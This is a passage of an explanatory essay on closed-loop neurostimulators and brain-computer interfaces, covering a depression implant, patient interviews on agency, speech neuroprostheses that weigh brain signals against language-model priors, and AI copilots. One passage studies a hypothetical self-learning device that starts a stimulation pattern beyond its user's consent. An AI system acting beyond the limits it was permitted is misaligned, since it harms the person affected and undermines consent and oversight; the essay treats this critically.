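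The team also tested where stimulation helped and found that the best site was the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward pathway. They then removed the temporary electrodes and implanted an RNS device with one lead in the amygdala and another in the reward region. When gamma power in the amygdala crossed a threshold, the device stimulated the reward region for six seconds. The researchers chose a current of 1 milliampere because it improved her mood and she couldn't feel the stimulation. At 2 milliamperes she could feel it, and on some trials it made her response worse.

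The signal crossed the threshold 468 times a day on average. Stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep, so the team capped the bursts at 300 a day, or 30 minutes in total. She reached the cap on 81 per cent of days, at about 7.40 p.m. on average. The count did not reset until 7 a.m., so on most nights the device gave no stimulation, regardless of the activity in her amygdala.

Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 out of 54 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. Under usual treatment, only about 3.5 per cent of patients with such resistant depression are in remission after a year. The improvement is striking, but it comes from a single patient, and the clinicians sometimes knew which settings she was getting. Scangos and colleagues say that only a large randomised trial could show whether the method works.

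In 2021, Medical Xpress described FDA approval as "still far down the road", and researchers are still looking for suitable signals. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a study of 26 patients with depression in which a slower rhythm in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis tracked momentary anxiety. The team explored this rhythm as a possible trigger for stimulation.

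This kind of trigger may respond to ordinary sadness as well as depression. To make the woman's mood vary during the recordings, the researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media. The device measures only gamma power, so if a painful memory raises it far enough, she will get six seconds of stimulation.

*Modulating Agency* (Brown, 2019), a dissertation on how stimulators affect their users' agency, divides the closed loop into recording, classifying and triggering, and argues that each part reflects the assumptions and biases of the people and institutions behind it. In the depression study, the researchers decided what counted as a bad state, which brain activity would represent it, and how many bursts a day were enough. The woman influenced the design by supplying the ratings and reporting the lost sleep, but she had no say over any particular burst.

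### Reports from users, and how few there are

The best evidence about living with a closed-loop stimulator comes from epilepsy. For *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*, Haeusermann and colleagues (2021) followed 12 RNS patients and their family caregivers at one American medical centre for two years, sitting in on clinic visits and holding long interviews. Participants generally did not attribute any change in the patient's personality or self-perception to the implant or the stimulation.

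Patients did report that the device changed how they understood their illness. It stores recordings of brain activity, and looking at these gave patients and clinicians a shared vocabulary for talking about seizures. Hannah Galvin, by contrast, learned about her hidden seizures from an alarm that hardly ever stopped.

In the publisher's announcement, Haeusermann says the implants "did not transform patients' sense of self or personality". The interviews don't fully support this, because a patient can change without noticing it or without attributing it to the device. The caregivers' agreement strengthens the claim, since relatives often notice changes that patients miss. But with only 12 patients, the study could easily have missed a less common effect. If the device changed one patient in ten, more than a quarter of samples that size would include no one it had changed.

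In addition, doctors used the device in these patients to treat seizures. According to Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self or personality* (2021), the researchers noted that future devices might treat psychiatric disorders specifically by altering personality and behaviour. Scangos and colleagues used the same RNS hardware to treat depression, with different electrode placement and a different aim for the stimulation. The epilepsy study is therefore reassuring about automatic stimulation itself, but much less so about automatic stimulation of mood and reward circuits.

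In a focus group and telephone interviews, Klein and colleagues (2016) asked 15 people with open-loop stimulators what they thought of a closed-loop one. Kögel, Schmid and colleagues (2019) report in *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of research on users, that some participants accepted the idea, while others were ambivalent or opposed it in principle. Some expected to express themselves better, and others feared that the device would distort their sense of self.

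Participants also worried that other people might hold the device responsible for what they said or did. Some already faced something similar at home, where relatives answered every complaint by telling them to flip a switch or get their settings adjusted. Participants thought they would have to trust researchers more with their data, and found it hard to understand all the risks they would be consenting to.

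These 15 people had lived with a stimulator, so their views deserve more weight than the general public's. But they were predicting how they would feel, and they may not all have had the same device in mind. Kögel and colleagues describe it both as a closed loop and as "self-controlled". A patient who wants to stay in control may welcome the device if she pictures commanding it with her own brain signals, but turn it down if she pictures an algorithm in charge.

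Even reports from actual users can be misread. Richter points out that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the investigator means self-determination. For example, a man who says adaptive stimulation gave him back his autonomy may mean that he can button his own shirt again.

Clinical trials have largely not explored whether closed-loop devices affect patients' sense of identity. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of these devices and found only one with a dedicated assessment of ethical considerations. When the others mentioned ethics, they mainly reported that a review board had approved the work. Only 9 studies reported measuring quality of life before treatment, and 15 reported measuring it afterwards. All those that used standard quality-of-life scales reported significant improvement.

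Doctors may have discussed identity with their patients even if their clinical report doesn't mention it, and some teams publish such work separately. The larger gap is that none of the 66 studies tested an implant in patients with depression. Twenty tested deep brain stimulation, all for movement disorders, 18 tested RNS for epilepsy, and 21 tested stimulation of the vagus nerve in the neck, nearly all for epilepsy. The only study with depressed patients gave them feedback from a brain scanner. Philosophers worry most about closed loops that regulate mood, and these studies contain no evidence about what it is like to live with one.

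The studies show that mood matters even when doctors are treating something else. Four papers reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour among RNS patients. In one long follow-up, 9.8 per cent of participants had a suicidality-related event, most of whom had a history of depression, and two patients died by suicide. These figures don't show that the stimulation caused the events, and in a trial with a sham group, such events were not significantly more common among patients who received real stimulation. One team suggested that patients whose mood improves may regain the energy to act on suicidal thoughts, and called for more research. A clinic that asks RNS patients only about their seizures could miss suicidal thoughts.

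### The person in the loop

In 2017, the philosopher Sara Goering and her colleagues gave the best-known statement of the worry about closed loops, arguing that self-adjusting stimulators may take the person "out of the loop" in areas where conscious control, or at least the appearance of it, is a hallmark of agency. People might mind if a device controlled their sadness, anger or interest in other people without their input, though few would mind if it controlled their tremor that way.

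People do not normally control their moods from moment to moment, though, and the woman in the depression study had been unable to control hers since childhood. Patients with open-loop stimulators also live with settings that somebody else chose. The main risk of a closed loop is that clinicians may stop asking patients how they feel, because the recordings can guide the stimulation instead.

Goering and her colleagues did not conclude that such devices must reduce agency. On their relational account, people rarely act entirely alone, because they depend on others to understand what they intend and to help them carry it out. A friend who finishes a hesitant speaker's sentence may help her say what she means or put words in her mouth, depending on how well he listens and whether she can correct him. In a later version of the account, which Tesink and colleagues quote, Goering, Timothy Brown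 and Eran Klein suggest that users might come to see a device as "a supportive helper".

Brown develops this account in his dissertation. Some people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder say they cannot tell whether an action was their own or a side effect. He thinks it is misleading to picture the stimulator as an outside force that takes agency away or restores it. Users have to learn to work with it, which can involve trade-offs. Stimulation can slur speech, for example, so a patient with a movement disorder might have to choose between a steadier hand and a clearer voice. Brown calls the skills involved "agential competence".

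*Deep brain stimulation and relational agency* (2020), a sympathetic commentary, accepts that a stimulator is more than a prop and less than a full agent. It considers what it means to have a relationship with such a device, and how closed loops might change the relationships that are possible. It adds that how a patient relates to her device depends on her relationships with other people.

The word "helper" is hard to take literally. In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish trusting someone from relying on them. People rely on whatever behaves predictably, but they trust those they expect to act out of good will or to uphold their values. Assistive devices don't seem able to do either. Goering, Brown and Klein also co-wrote this paper, so their talk of a helper is probably best read as advice about how to live with a device. The people who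 program the device and look after the patient are the ones who can show her good will.

Tesink and colleagues also point out that two people acting together usually have some awareness of what the other intends, while a user is unlikely to know what an opaque algorithm will do next. The problem is worse when she can't feel the stimulation. Someone with an open-loop device can learn what a setting does to her by living with it for a week. The woman in the depression study couldn't learn this way, because the researchers had deliberately made each burst imperceptible. They had a good reason, to avoid interrupting her life, but it left her less able to work with the device in the way Brown describes.

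Schönau and colleagues also set out which parts of agency a neural device can affect. They identify four dimensions and link each to something an agent needs to be able to do:

- **Responsibility** depends on being able to control what one does intentionally.
- **Privacy** depends on being able to negotiate other people's access to one's information, decisions and body.
- **Authenticity** depends on being able to connect one's past, present and hoped-for selves.
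- **Trust** depends on being able to rely on oneself when interpreting what one senses.

In one of Schönau and colleagues' invented cases, Cora, a 28-year-old with severe depression who used to love dancing with friends, joins a trial of closed-loop stimulation, hoping to become outgoing and carefree again. If it works, it may restore her sense of continuity with the Cora her friends remember. But suppose she later insults one of those friends and wonders whether the stimulation made her do it. Her doctors could check the recordings to see whether the device was active at the time. This might help settle who was responsible, but the doctors would be examining her brain activity during a private quarrel. Schönau and colleagues argue that ethicists miss such effects by studying each dimension separately.

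They discuss trust mainly in connection with artificial touch from a robotic limb. In *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients*, Walton (2021) suggests extending the discussion to deep brain stimulation. Cora would then have trouble trusting herself about her moods. If she feels hopeful after meeting someone, she may wonder whether she likes him or whether the device has just switched on.

Critics have objected that privacy and authenticity each combine several things, and that illness or a device can impair some kinds of control while leaving others intact. Another commentary, *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency: The Narrative as Unifying Mechanism* (2021), proposes that a person's narrative unifies the four dimensions. This works well for authenticity but less well for privacy, because a company could copy Cora's recordings without her finding out, and her story about herself would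 stay the same.

The map is most useful as a checklist for clinicians. It doesn't show how to weigh a gain in one dimension against a loss in another. It covers the user's sense of agency rather than her agency itself, and it doesn't settle whether a device has wronged her.

### Patient X

A closed-loop device could affect a patient's mind in ways she never agreed to, even if no one hacks it and her doctors are careful. Shaw and colleagues define mental integrity as the capacity to keep control over one's thoughts, behaviour and mental states, and note that the technology's ordinary functioning may threaten it. Tesink and colleagues ask whether a device could violate its user's rights in such a case.

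Their invented patient X has a device that regulates her mood. She has agreed to let a self-learning algorithm adjust the stimulation, and her doctors have told her it will act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and begins a new pattern of stimulation that acts on the dopamine reward circuits and makes her euphoric, as a drug might. The episode never develops, but X becomes impulsive and less able to control herself.

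Stimulating the reward system isn't wrong in itself, and Scangos and colleagues did so deliberately with their patient's consent. But X had agreed to something else, and agreeing to a device that adapts does not mean agreeing to everything it might do. Tesink and colleagues compare X's device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, finds another problem that is not life-threatening, and operates on that too.

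It is harder to say who infringed her rights. Only a moral agent can violate someone's rights, so lightning that triggers a seizure does not. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the violator is the designer, whose control shrinks as the algorithm learns, or the doctor, who did not choose the new pattern and may not have known about it. That leaves the device. For the sake of argument, they assume that a system can have a minimal kind of moral agency if it operates without outside control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, though they concede that many philosophers would also require consciousness. It is doubtful that today's RNS device meets even the weaker standard, because it applies a rule that a doctor wrote and can't change that rule.

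If the device is a moral agent, the next question is whether it is a separate one. Tesink and colleagues consider three views:

| View | Relation between X and her device | Did the device infringe her rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Each acts separately, and the device's actions affect her mind | Yes, if the stimulation went beyond her consent |
| One agent | The device has become part of her own agency | No, because people hold these rights only against others |
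| Hybrid | They are separate agents who sometimes act as one | Only if they were acting separately at the time |

On the one-agent view, X's euphoria is no more an infringement than an unwanted memory would be. A doctor who notices the euphoria and leaves the device on might be negligent, but on this view he could not be complicit in an infringement, because there would be no infringer for him to assist.

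Tesink and colleagues conclude that full integration seems to prevent the device from infringing its user's rights. This conclusion follows from the one-agent view, which they don't endorse, if rights hold only against others. But someone who is sure that X's rights were infringed could reject the one-agent view because it implies they weren't.

This reverse argument works only if no human infringed her rights, and the case for that is weak. Current reaches only the tissue near an electrode, so X's device could stimulate her reward circuits only because somebody had placed electrodes near those circuits and left the algorithm free to use them. A man who promises to keep his dog off his neighbour's land breaks that promise if he leaves the gate open and the dog wanders over. X could have a similar complaint against the people who offered her one treatment and installed a device able to deliver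 another. That complaint would hold even if the device had become part of her, so her case does not refute every version of the one-agent view.

It does count heavily against Tesink and colleagues' reason for holding the view. They suggest that a device might become part of the user's agency when it plays a large part in causing her mental states and actions. By that standard, the more a device determines what she wants, the less protection she has against it. A domineering husband may cause most of what his wife wants and does, but nobody concludes that they are one agent or that he can no longer wrong her. Adams and Aizawa attribute a similar mistake about coupling to the extended mind thesis.

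Tesink and colleagues cite Glannon's argument that sharing control with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of one's own brain. This is a good reply to the claim that automatic stimulation always undermines agency, since much of what a healthy brain does is automatic. But it doesn't show that everything a device does belongs to its user, because people disown some of what their own brains produce too.

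A better test would be whether the device's actions serve the purposes X agreed to and whether she can correct them. The mood stabilisation she wanted might then count as part of her agency, while the euphoric pattern would not. This would also help the hybrid view, which requires a way to tell when user and device are acting together. X's approval at the time can't be the test, because a euphoric patient is likely to approve of her euphoria. Her doctors would have to go by the terms she set beforehand, or turn the stimulation down and ask her.

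Whether or not the device is a moral agent, X could have a right to have the people who build and run it keep it within the limits she accepted. Tesink and colleagues doubt that safeguards would always be practical, because a device that had to wait for a doctor's approval might act too late to stop a seizure or an acute episode. Fixed limits avoid that delay. In the depression study, the woman's device stopped after 300 bursts without anyone having to make a decision. X's doctors could also have restricted the algorithm in advance to certain contacts, currents and daily totals.

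The euphoric pattern averted X's depressive episode, and a device with such limits might have let it happen. Some patients would accept a risk of euphoria to avoid another depression, and they could agree to wider limits. A device could also keep to its permitted contacts and currents for years while its user gradually became more impulsive, and her clinicians would find out only if they kept asking her and the people who know her.

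## Brain-computer interfaces that move and speak for their users

Unlike a closed-loop stimulator, a BCI that moves a robotic arm or speaks for a paralysed person normally acts on an estimate of her command. Engineers often improve that estimate with information that doesn't come from her brain, so a sentence may appear on her screen partly because she meant it and partly because people often say it.

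### Nine users on who moved the arm

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people with physical impairments for *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020). The participants were aged 24 to 77 and had tried BCIs in medical research. Eight had managed to operate one. Two of these, whom the researchers call Neil and Nicole, had electrodes in the motor cortex and steered a robotic arm. The other six used a cap of electrodes on the scalp to paint, write emails, play a racing game or train with an exoskeleton.

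All eight felt that they were the ones acting. Kögel and colleagues attribute this feeling partly to the output usually matching what the user intended, and partly to users thinking of the BCI as a tool that does nothing by itself. Walter, who used a cap, estimated that the system carried out his command about 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent it did something else, "but still, it was me who was active".

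Nicole said the robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training, and she began to say "I moved right" instead of saying she had moved the computer right. Zhao and Lin cite this change of wording as a sign that a device has become part of its user's bodily and cognitive self. But she was the only one of the nine to call the arm hers. Neil controlled a robotic arm through the same kind of implant, and it usually felt to him like using a tool. Mrs Edlinger, who painted at home with her BCI, called it a "friendly helper" and said she had remained the same person.

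Some users did say BCI training had changed how they saw themselves. Nicole, whose body was deteriorating, concluded that her brain was the most important part of her and was still working. Robert, who is paraplegic, felt that his legs belonged to him again, although they still did not move. Taking part in research may explain some of these changes. Nicole had gone to an office three days a week and worked with a team, and after the study she missed that more than she missed the arm. Neil got to meet President Obama. Experiences like these could improve a person's opinion of herself even if the arm had never felt like hers.

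Users disagreed about who was to blame for errors. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating. Wolfgang felt responsible because the computer "just can't help it", though he also wondered whether it had measured his brain badly or had too little time. The two users with implants mostly blamed the equipment. Nicole said her brain was doing what it was supposed to do, so the technicians usually had to work out what was wrong with the training, the hardware or the software.

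Neither attitude is clearly mistaken, because the user often can't tell whether a wrong letter came from a lapse of attention or a poor recording. Blaming oneself can also cause more errors, so a mistake that begins in the machine can lead to one that really is the user's. Robert found that if he cared about one error he was likely to make another. Rudi, who raced in BCI competitions, said that a user must be "completely" dead inside, because emotions disturbed the signal.

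### Measuring the feeling of control

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced errors, whereas interviewers have to rely on a user's memory of many sessions in which nobody knows exactly what caused each error. Their participant was a man with a spinal cord injury who had used his implant for two years. The implant recorded from the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and a computer decoded which of four movements he was attempting: opening the hand, closing it, bending the thumb or extending it. Electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to move his own hand.

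The man could not see this hand. A screen above it showed a virtual hand, and the researchers could make either hand perform the movement he had attempted or the opposite one. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement and how confident he was. When both kinds of feedback varied, he answered as follows.

| Virtual hand he saw | His own hand | Trials on which he said he had generated the movement |
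|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 68.9% |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52.2% |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 7.6% |

Feeling the right movement increased his sense of agency more than seeing it did. The most surprising result is in the third row, where his real hand closed when he had tried to open it, or the reverse, while he watched a virtual hand make the movement he intended. On about half of these trials, he still said that he had generated the movement. His injury had left him with little feeling in his real hand, so he may have been answering about the virtual one.

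The wrong movement also affected the decoder. Before the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex reflected what the man intended. Afterwards it reflected the movement the stimulation had produced, and the decoder's evidence for that movement rose. A system that keeps reading the brain after an error may therefore decode the effect of the error as a new intention.

When what he saw and what he felt conflicted, the type of conflict explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in his answers. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed these trials and found that a rhythm of about 8 cycles per second in his motor cortex was a better predictor. Where the rhythm was in its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved helped predict whether he would say the movement was his. His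 feeling of control therefore depended partly on the state of his brain before the movement began. They found a related pattern in healthy volunteers with scalp electrodes, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one man with a long-standing injury.

Other experiments have made people feel more in control than they were. *Mine Works Better* reviews several that used sham feedback, in which the machine reported success regardless of the person's brain activity. In one, people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when 80 per cent of their attempts succeeded, and at 4.6 when sham successes raised the rate to 90 per cent. In another, sham successes helped people who had been doing badly to improve, but those who had been doing well got worse.

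A mismatch between brain activity and feedback normally lowers the sense of agency, and Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) also found this in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. But the sense of agency could stay high when the mismatch corrected a movement the person was controlling badly. People seem to accept help as their own action if it achieves what they intended. That makes assisted devices more comfortable to use, but it also makes a user's feeling of control a poor measure of how much she contributes.

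### How a speech implant combines the signal with a language model

Speech implants have relied on this kind of outside help for years. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* describes a system in which a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely it is that the user is trying to produce each phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words. The system then looks for the sentence that best fits both these estimates and its language model.

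The principle, which *Brain-to-text* sets out for an earlier decoder, is Bayes' rule:

P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

The left side is the probability that the user means a certain word, given her recorded brain activity. It is proportional to the probability of that activity if she meant the word, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability of the word before anyone looks at the signal. The language model supplies the prior.

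Suppose a friend asks a woman how she is, and she tries to say "bad". The signal favours "bad" over "good" by 0.6 to 0.4. In the language model's training text, people asked this question said "good" four times as often as "bad".

| Word | Signal | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.44. The system outputs "good", although her brain activity favoured "bad".

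The prior outweighs the signal whenever it favours one word more strongly than the signal favours the other. Here the prior favours "good" by four to one, so "bad" is more probable only if the signal favours it by more than four to one (0.8 to 0.2). With a signal of 0.9 to 0.1, "bad" would have a probability of about 0.69.

Now suppose the signal is always this weak, so that without the language model the system picks the right word 60 per cent of the time, whichever word she means. With the language model, it always outputs "good". If she means "good" 80 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 80 per cent, but she can never say "bad". If she is seriously ill and means "bad" half the time, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is worse than using the signal alone. The language model improves accuracy only if she talks like the people whose sentences trained it.

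Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* that a language model brings the output closer to what the user meant, because decoding from brain activity alone is so inaccurate. They are answering the criticism that language models trade the user's control for efficiency. The results in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* support their argument. The system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong in live use, and a better language model, applied to the recordings afterwards, reduced this to 17.4 per cent. The error rate for phonemes stayed at 19.7 per cent, so all of the improvement came from outside the user's brain.

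This is a good defence of using a language model, but an average error rate doesn't show which sentences still contain errors. The example suggests that errors will be more common in unusual sentences, such as a joke or a refusal where most people would agree. Researchers could test this by asking users to attempt equal numbers of probable and improbable sentences and reporting the error rate for each group.

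A clearer signal reduces the problem. If the signal favoured "bad" by 0.99 to 0.01, the same prior would leave "good" with a probability of about 4 per cent. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports a word error rate of 0.44 per cent in its participant's first session, with a 50-word vocabulary.

### What confirmation and correction restore

The woman in the example can get her word back if she can reject the system's choice. Suppose the system shows "good" on the screen before speaking it, she can cancel it by attempting to move her hand, and the system reads this command correctly 98 times in 100. When she cancels, the odds in favour of "bad" are multiplied by 49, and its probability rises from 27 to about 95 per cent. The language model's prior is the same as before, but she has given the system a much clearer signal.

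Sankaran and colleagues recommend this sort of control signal, and note that an implant placed for speech can also detect attempted hand movements reliably. Once the user has objected to a word, they suggest, the system could offer the next most likely alternatives, let her spell the word, or ask her to repeat it and combine the evidence from each attempt. Repetition is slow when the signal is weak. If the signal favors "bad" by only 0.6 to 0.4, she would have to say the word four times before the combined signal outweighed the prior, assuming the decoder's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the decoder misreads her in the same way every time, repeating the word won't help.

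One man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, already corrects his implant's output in daily life. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he has used the implant independently almost daily since about nine months after surgery. The words appear on a screen one at a time, and he can correct them with his gaze or a cursor he moves with his brain activity. He then rates the sentence's accuracy and can have it read aloud by a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness.

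That order lets him control what others hear him say, but it takes time. Most prospective users want normal conversation, which leaves little time for checking. If an implant turns brain activity directly into sound, the listener hears an error as soon as the user does, and the user can only retract it by saying something more. Sankaran and colleagues would let users choose between speed and accuracy depending on the situation, with accuracy coming first in settings like legal testimony.

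Confirmation also works only if the user pays attention. After approving forty correct sentences in a row, a user may approve the next one without reading it, and a tired user may accept "good" because it is close enough to what they meant.

### Inner speech

Most speech implants require the user to attempt to speak, which can be exhausting for someone who is partly paralysed. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether an implant could decode words people only imagine saying. Three participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the system got 26 to 54 per cent wrong. Participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort.

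Inner speech produced much the same patterns in the motor cortex as attempted speech, only weaker. A weaker signal makes the intended word harder to distinguish from others, so the language model would probably determine more of the output, leaving the user with less control. Because the patterns are similar, an implant could also pick up words that the user never meant to share.

In 2023, Sankaran and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that implants in the regions that control speech movements would pick up words that users did not intend to say. Kunz and colleagues later found evidence that this can happen. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the system decoded tended to rise as they counted, though nobody had told them to count in words. When a participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows, activity in a speech area showed traces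 of the directions. But when participants thought freely about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. For implants that decode inner speech, they had one participant imagine a keyword to unlock the system, which detected the keyword's presence or absence with 98.75 per cent accuracy. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tested it in live use.

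The keyword lets the user decide when the system listens. It doesn't separate the words she means to share from stray ones that occur to her while the system is unlocked, so she would still need to check a sentence before anyone else saw it. An error rate of about one in eighty may also be too high for a device used all day.

Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, worry that others might treat brain data as a more candid account of a person's thoughts than her own testimony. They compare the person to a diarist who stops writing candidly when she learns that someone may read her diary. A further reason not to rank a speech implant's output above the user's word is that the decoded text partly reflects what other people usually say. This matters if the implant outputs "good" and the user insists that she was thinking "bad".

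### Copilots and drafted replies

Newer systems give the machine a larger part of the task. In shared control, an AI "copilot" estimates what the user is trying to achieve and helps complete the movement. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) tested this with electrodes on the scalp. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate and could use a robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, which had been impossible without help.

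A copilot's predictions about the user's goal work much like the prior in a speech implant. If a user usually reaches for the nearest cup, the copilot can steer a shaky movement towards it and be right most of the time. When he wants the cup behind it, the copilot pulls the arm the wrong way, and he needs a clearer signal than usual to resist. The experiments on sham feedback suggest that he will notice the help less when it succeeds, so he may overestimate his own control until he wants something the copilot does not predict. A fair test of a copilot would therefore include many such goals.

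Chatbots can similarly help implant users hold conversations. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, controls a computer cursor with an implant made by Neuralink. In 2025, MIT Technology Review described how he used a chatbot to draft replies. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

Smith saw the reply and liked it, so his case differs from an error by a speech implant. It also differs from autocorrection, because a language model in a speech implant tries to recover a sentence the user already has in mind, and Smith may never have thought of carrots. Sankaran and colleagues make the same distinction, between "autocorrect" and "autocomplete". They think autocompletion creates a real conflict between efficiency and control, because the system may save time without bringing the message any closer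 to what the user would have said.

### Whether the chosen words are the user's own

People regularly speak in words that someone else wrote. A widower may choose a poem to read at a funeral. When a president promises a tax cut in a speechwriter's words, people still treat the promise as the president's. On this reasoning, Smith made the carrot joke his own by understanding it, approving of it and sending it. His choices also reflect his taste, so a friend can learn something about him from the suggestions he picks. Help with wording may also support a speaker's agency on the relational account, as long as she can correct the wording.

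But a president can send a draft back, and the aide will write another. Someone who types slowly with an implant is in a weaker position. Suppose he can pick a suggested reply in two seconds but needs two minutes to write his own, and by then the conversation has moved on. His choice shows only that he preferred that reply to the other suggestions and to two minutes of silence, not that he would have said it if he could speak. The longer he would need to write his own reply, the weaker the evidence that the one he picks expresses what he thinks.

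The two sides are partly discussing different questions, whether Smith is answerable for the words and whether they show the listener what he is like. Smith is answerable for recommending carrots, since he chose to send the message. But a friend who concludes that he thought of the joke is wrong, because the chatbot supplied it. This hardly matters with a joke, but it matters more with an apology, because the recipient wants to know whether Smith is sorry. A well-drafted apology is evidence of that only if he would have taken some trouble to write it.

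Training the chatbot on the user's own messages would make its suggestions sound more like him than training it on other people's sentences, but it would favour what he used to say. If he has become blunter since his diagnosis, or has lost his faith, he would keep receiving suggestions that suit his earlier self, and accepting them would be easier than explaining how he has changed. His friends might then not notice the change. The system could avoid this by learning mainly from replies he wrote himself, rather than from suggestions he had accepted.

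To decide how much of the work a user can hand over, Richter distinguishes operational, strategic and moral levels of autonomy. Machines can carry out a task (operational) and work out how to reach a goal (strategic), but they cannot take on moral responsibility, so a person can delegate the first two levels without giving up her moral autonomy. This fits a robotic arm well, because a user who decides to pick up a cup loses nothing important if the machine works out how to bend the elbow.

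Conversation is harder to divide in this way. Choosing whether to answer a complaint with an apology, an excuse or a joke is partly strategic, but it also commits the speaker to admitting or denying that he did something wrong. If a chatbot offers three polite excuses, it has already made part of the moral decision. Smith's method would follow Richter's division more closely if the user first chose the kind of reply and the chatbot then suggested wording.

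The writers whom Kögel and colleagues cite also disagree about responsibility. Some say users are responsible for whatever their BCI produces, while others doubt this because it is unclear who is acting. Kögel and colleagues suggest that people and advanced machines are so intertwined that it is problematic to hold any single agent responsible for the result.

Many people and components contribute to what a brain-computer interface does. Nicole said that it had taken thousands of people to make her arm work and called herself "a cog in the wheel". But if everyone shares responsibility for a harmful sentence, perhaps nobody will have to put it right, so it is more useful to ask who could have prevented the error. A user who read a sentence and sent it is responsible for it in the ordinary way. If a synthetic voice spoke before she could check the sentence, she has not yet asserted anything,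 and the listener should ask whether she meant it. If a company removed the checking step to make its product faster, the company is responsible for the errors that step would have caught.

Users' own feelings are an unreliable guide to whether they or the machine caused an action or statement. Walter blamed himself for errors that may have been the machine's, and another user might blame the machine for an insult that he intended. Recordings could help settle such disputes, as in Cora's quarrel with her friend, but they would reduce privacy somewhat. For the woman who tried to say "bad", recordings would show that her brain activity favoured that word and that the prior changed it.

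Some decisions are too important to leave to a system that fills in likely answers. A doctor may have to ask a paralysed patient whether she wants to stay on a ventilator. For that conversation, the doctor should switch off the suggestions and the language model and use the most reliable yes-or-no signal she can produce. The doctor should also ask both whether she wants to continue and whether she wants to stop, because a system biased towards "yes" will give contradictory answers.

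## How far the implant cases carry over to AI assistants

In a speech implant that relies on a language model, an AI system already helps choose the user's words. But most people who write or think with an AI assistant have no implant. The table compares seven of the patients to help show which parts of their experience might apply to people without one.

| Patient | What the device did | Who controlled it | What the patient reported | Who else noticed | Could it be stopped? |
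|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch man, Parkinson's disease | Sent constant pulses that let him move but made him manic | His doctors | While unstimulated, he preferred mania to being bedridden | His doctors | Yes, but then he could not leave his bed |
| German man, OCD and anxiety | Sent constant pulses to the reward system | His neurologist | He wanted to be a "little happier" | His neurologist, who refused | Yes, but at 1 volt his anxiety was 8 out of 10 |
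| Adrian, OCD | Sent constant pulses to the reward system | His doctors | He had become the man he would have been without OCD | His wife, who felt he was not the man she married | Yes, but other settings brought back his compulsions |
| American woman, depression | Sent short bursts when it detected a brain signal | An algorithm, within limits the researchers set | Her mood improved, and she could not feel the bursts | Clinicians, using a depression scale | Yes, and it stopped itself after 300 bursts a day |
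| Rita Leggett, epilepsy | Warned her of seizures | She decided how to respond | "It became me" | The interviews include no relative's account | Yes, and her seizures returned after its removal |
| Patient 3, epilepsy | Warned her of seizures | She decided how to respond | She felt strange all the time and became depressed | The interviews include no relative's account | Yes, by removal |
| Nicole, physical impairment | Moved a robotic arm | She gave commands, which a decoder estimated | The arm "became my arm" | Not reported | Yes, her use of it ended with the study |

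Leggett and Patient 3 had the same device, but only Leggett welcomed it as part of herself. Nicole and Neil differed similarly over the robotic arm. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 interview studies and found similar contrasts. In one of these studies, one patient said that stimulation "becomes a part of who you are", while another said, "I hate it! I wish I could pull it out!"

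According to Starke and colleagues, how patients had related to their illness seemed crucial to how they felt about a device. The illness also affects whether doctors see new assertiveness as a problem or a success. In two of the studies, some people with OCD had an existential crisis when their symptoms suddenly improved, because the symptoms had filled so much of their day. Realistic expectations helped users cope with the practical difficulties of their devices.

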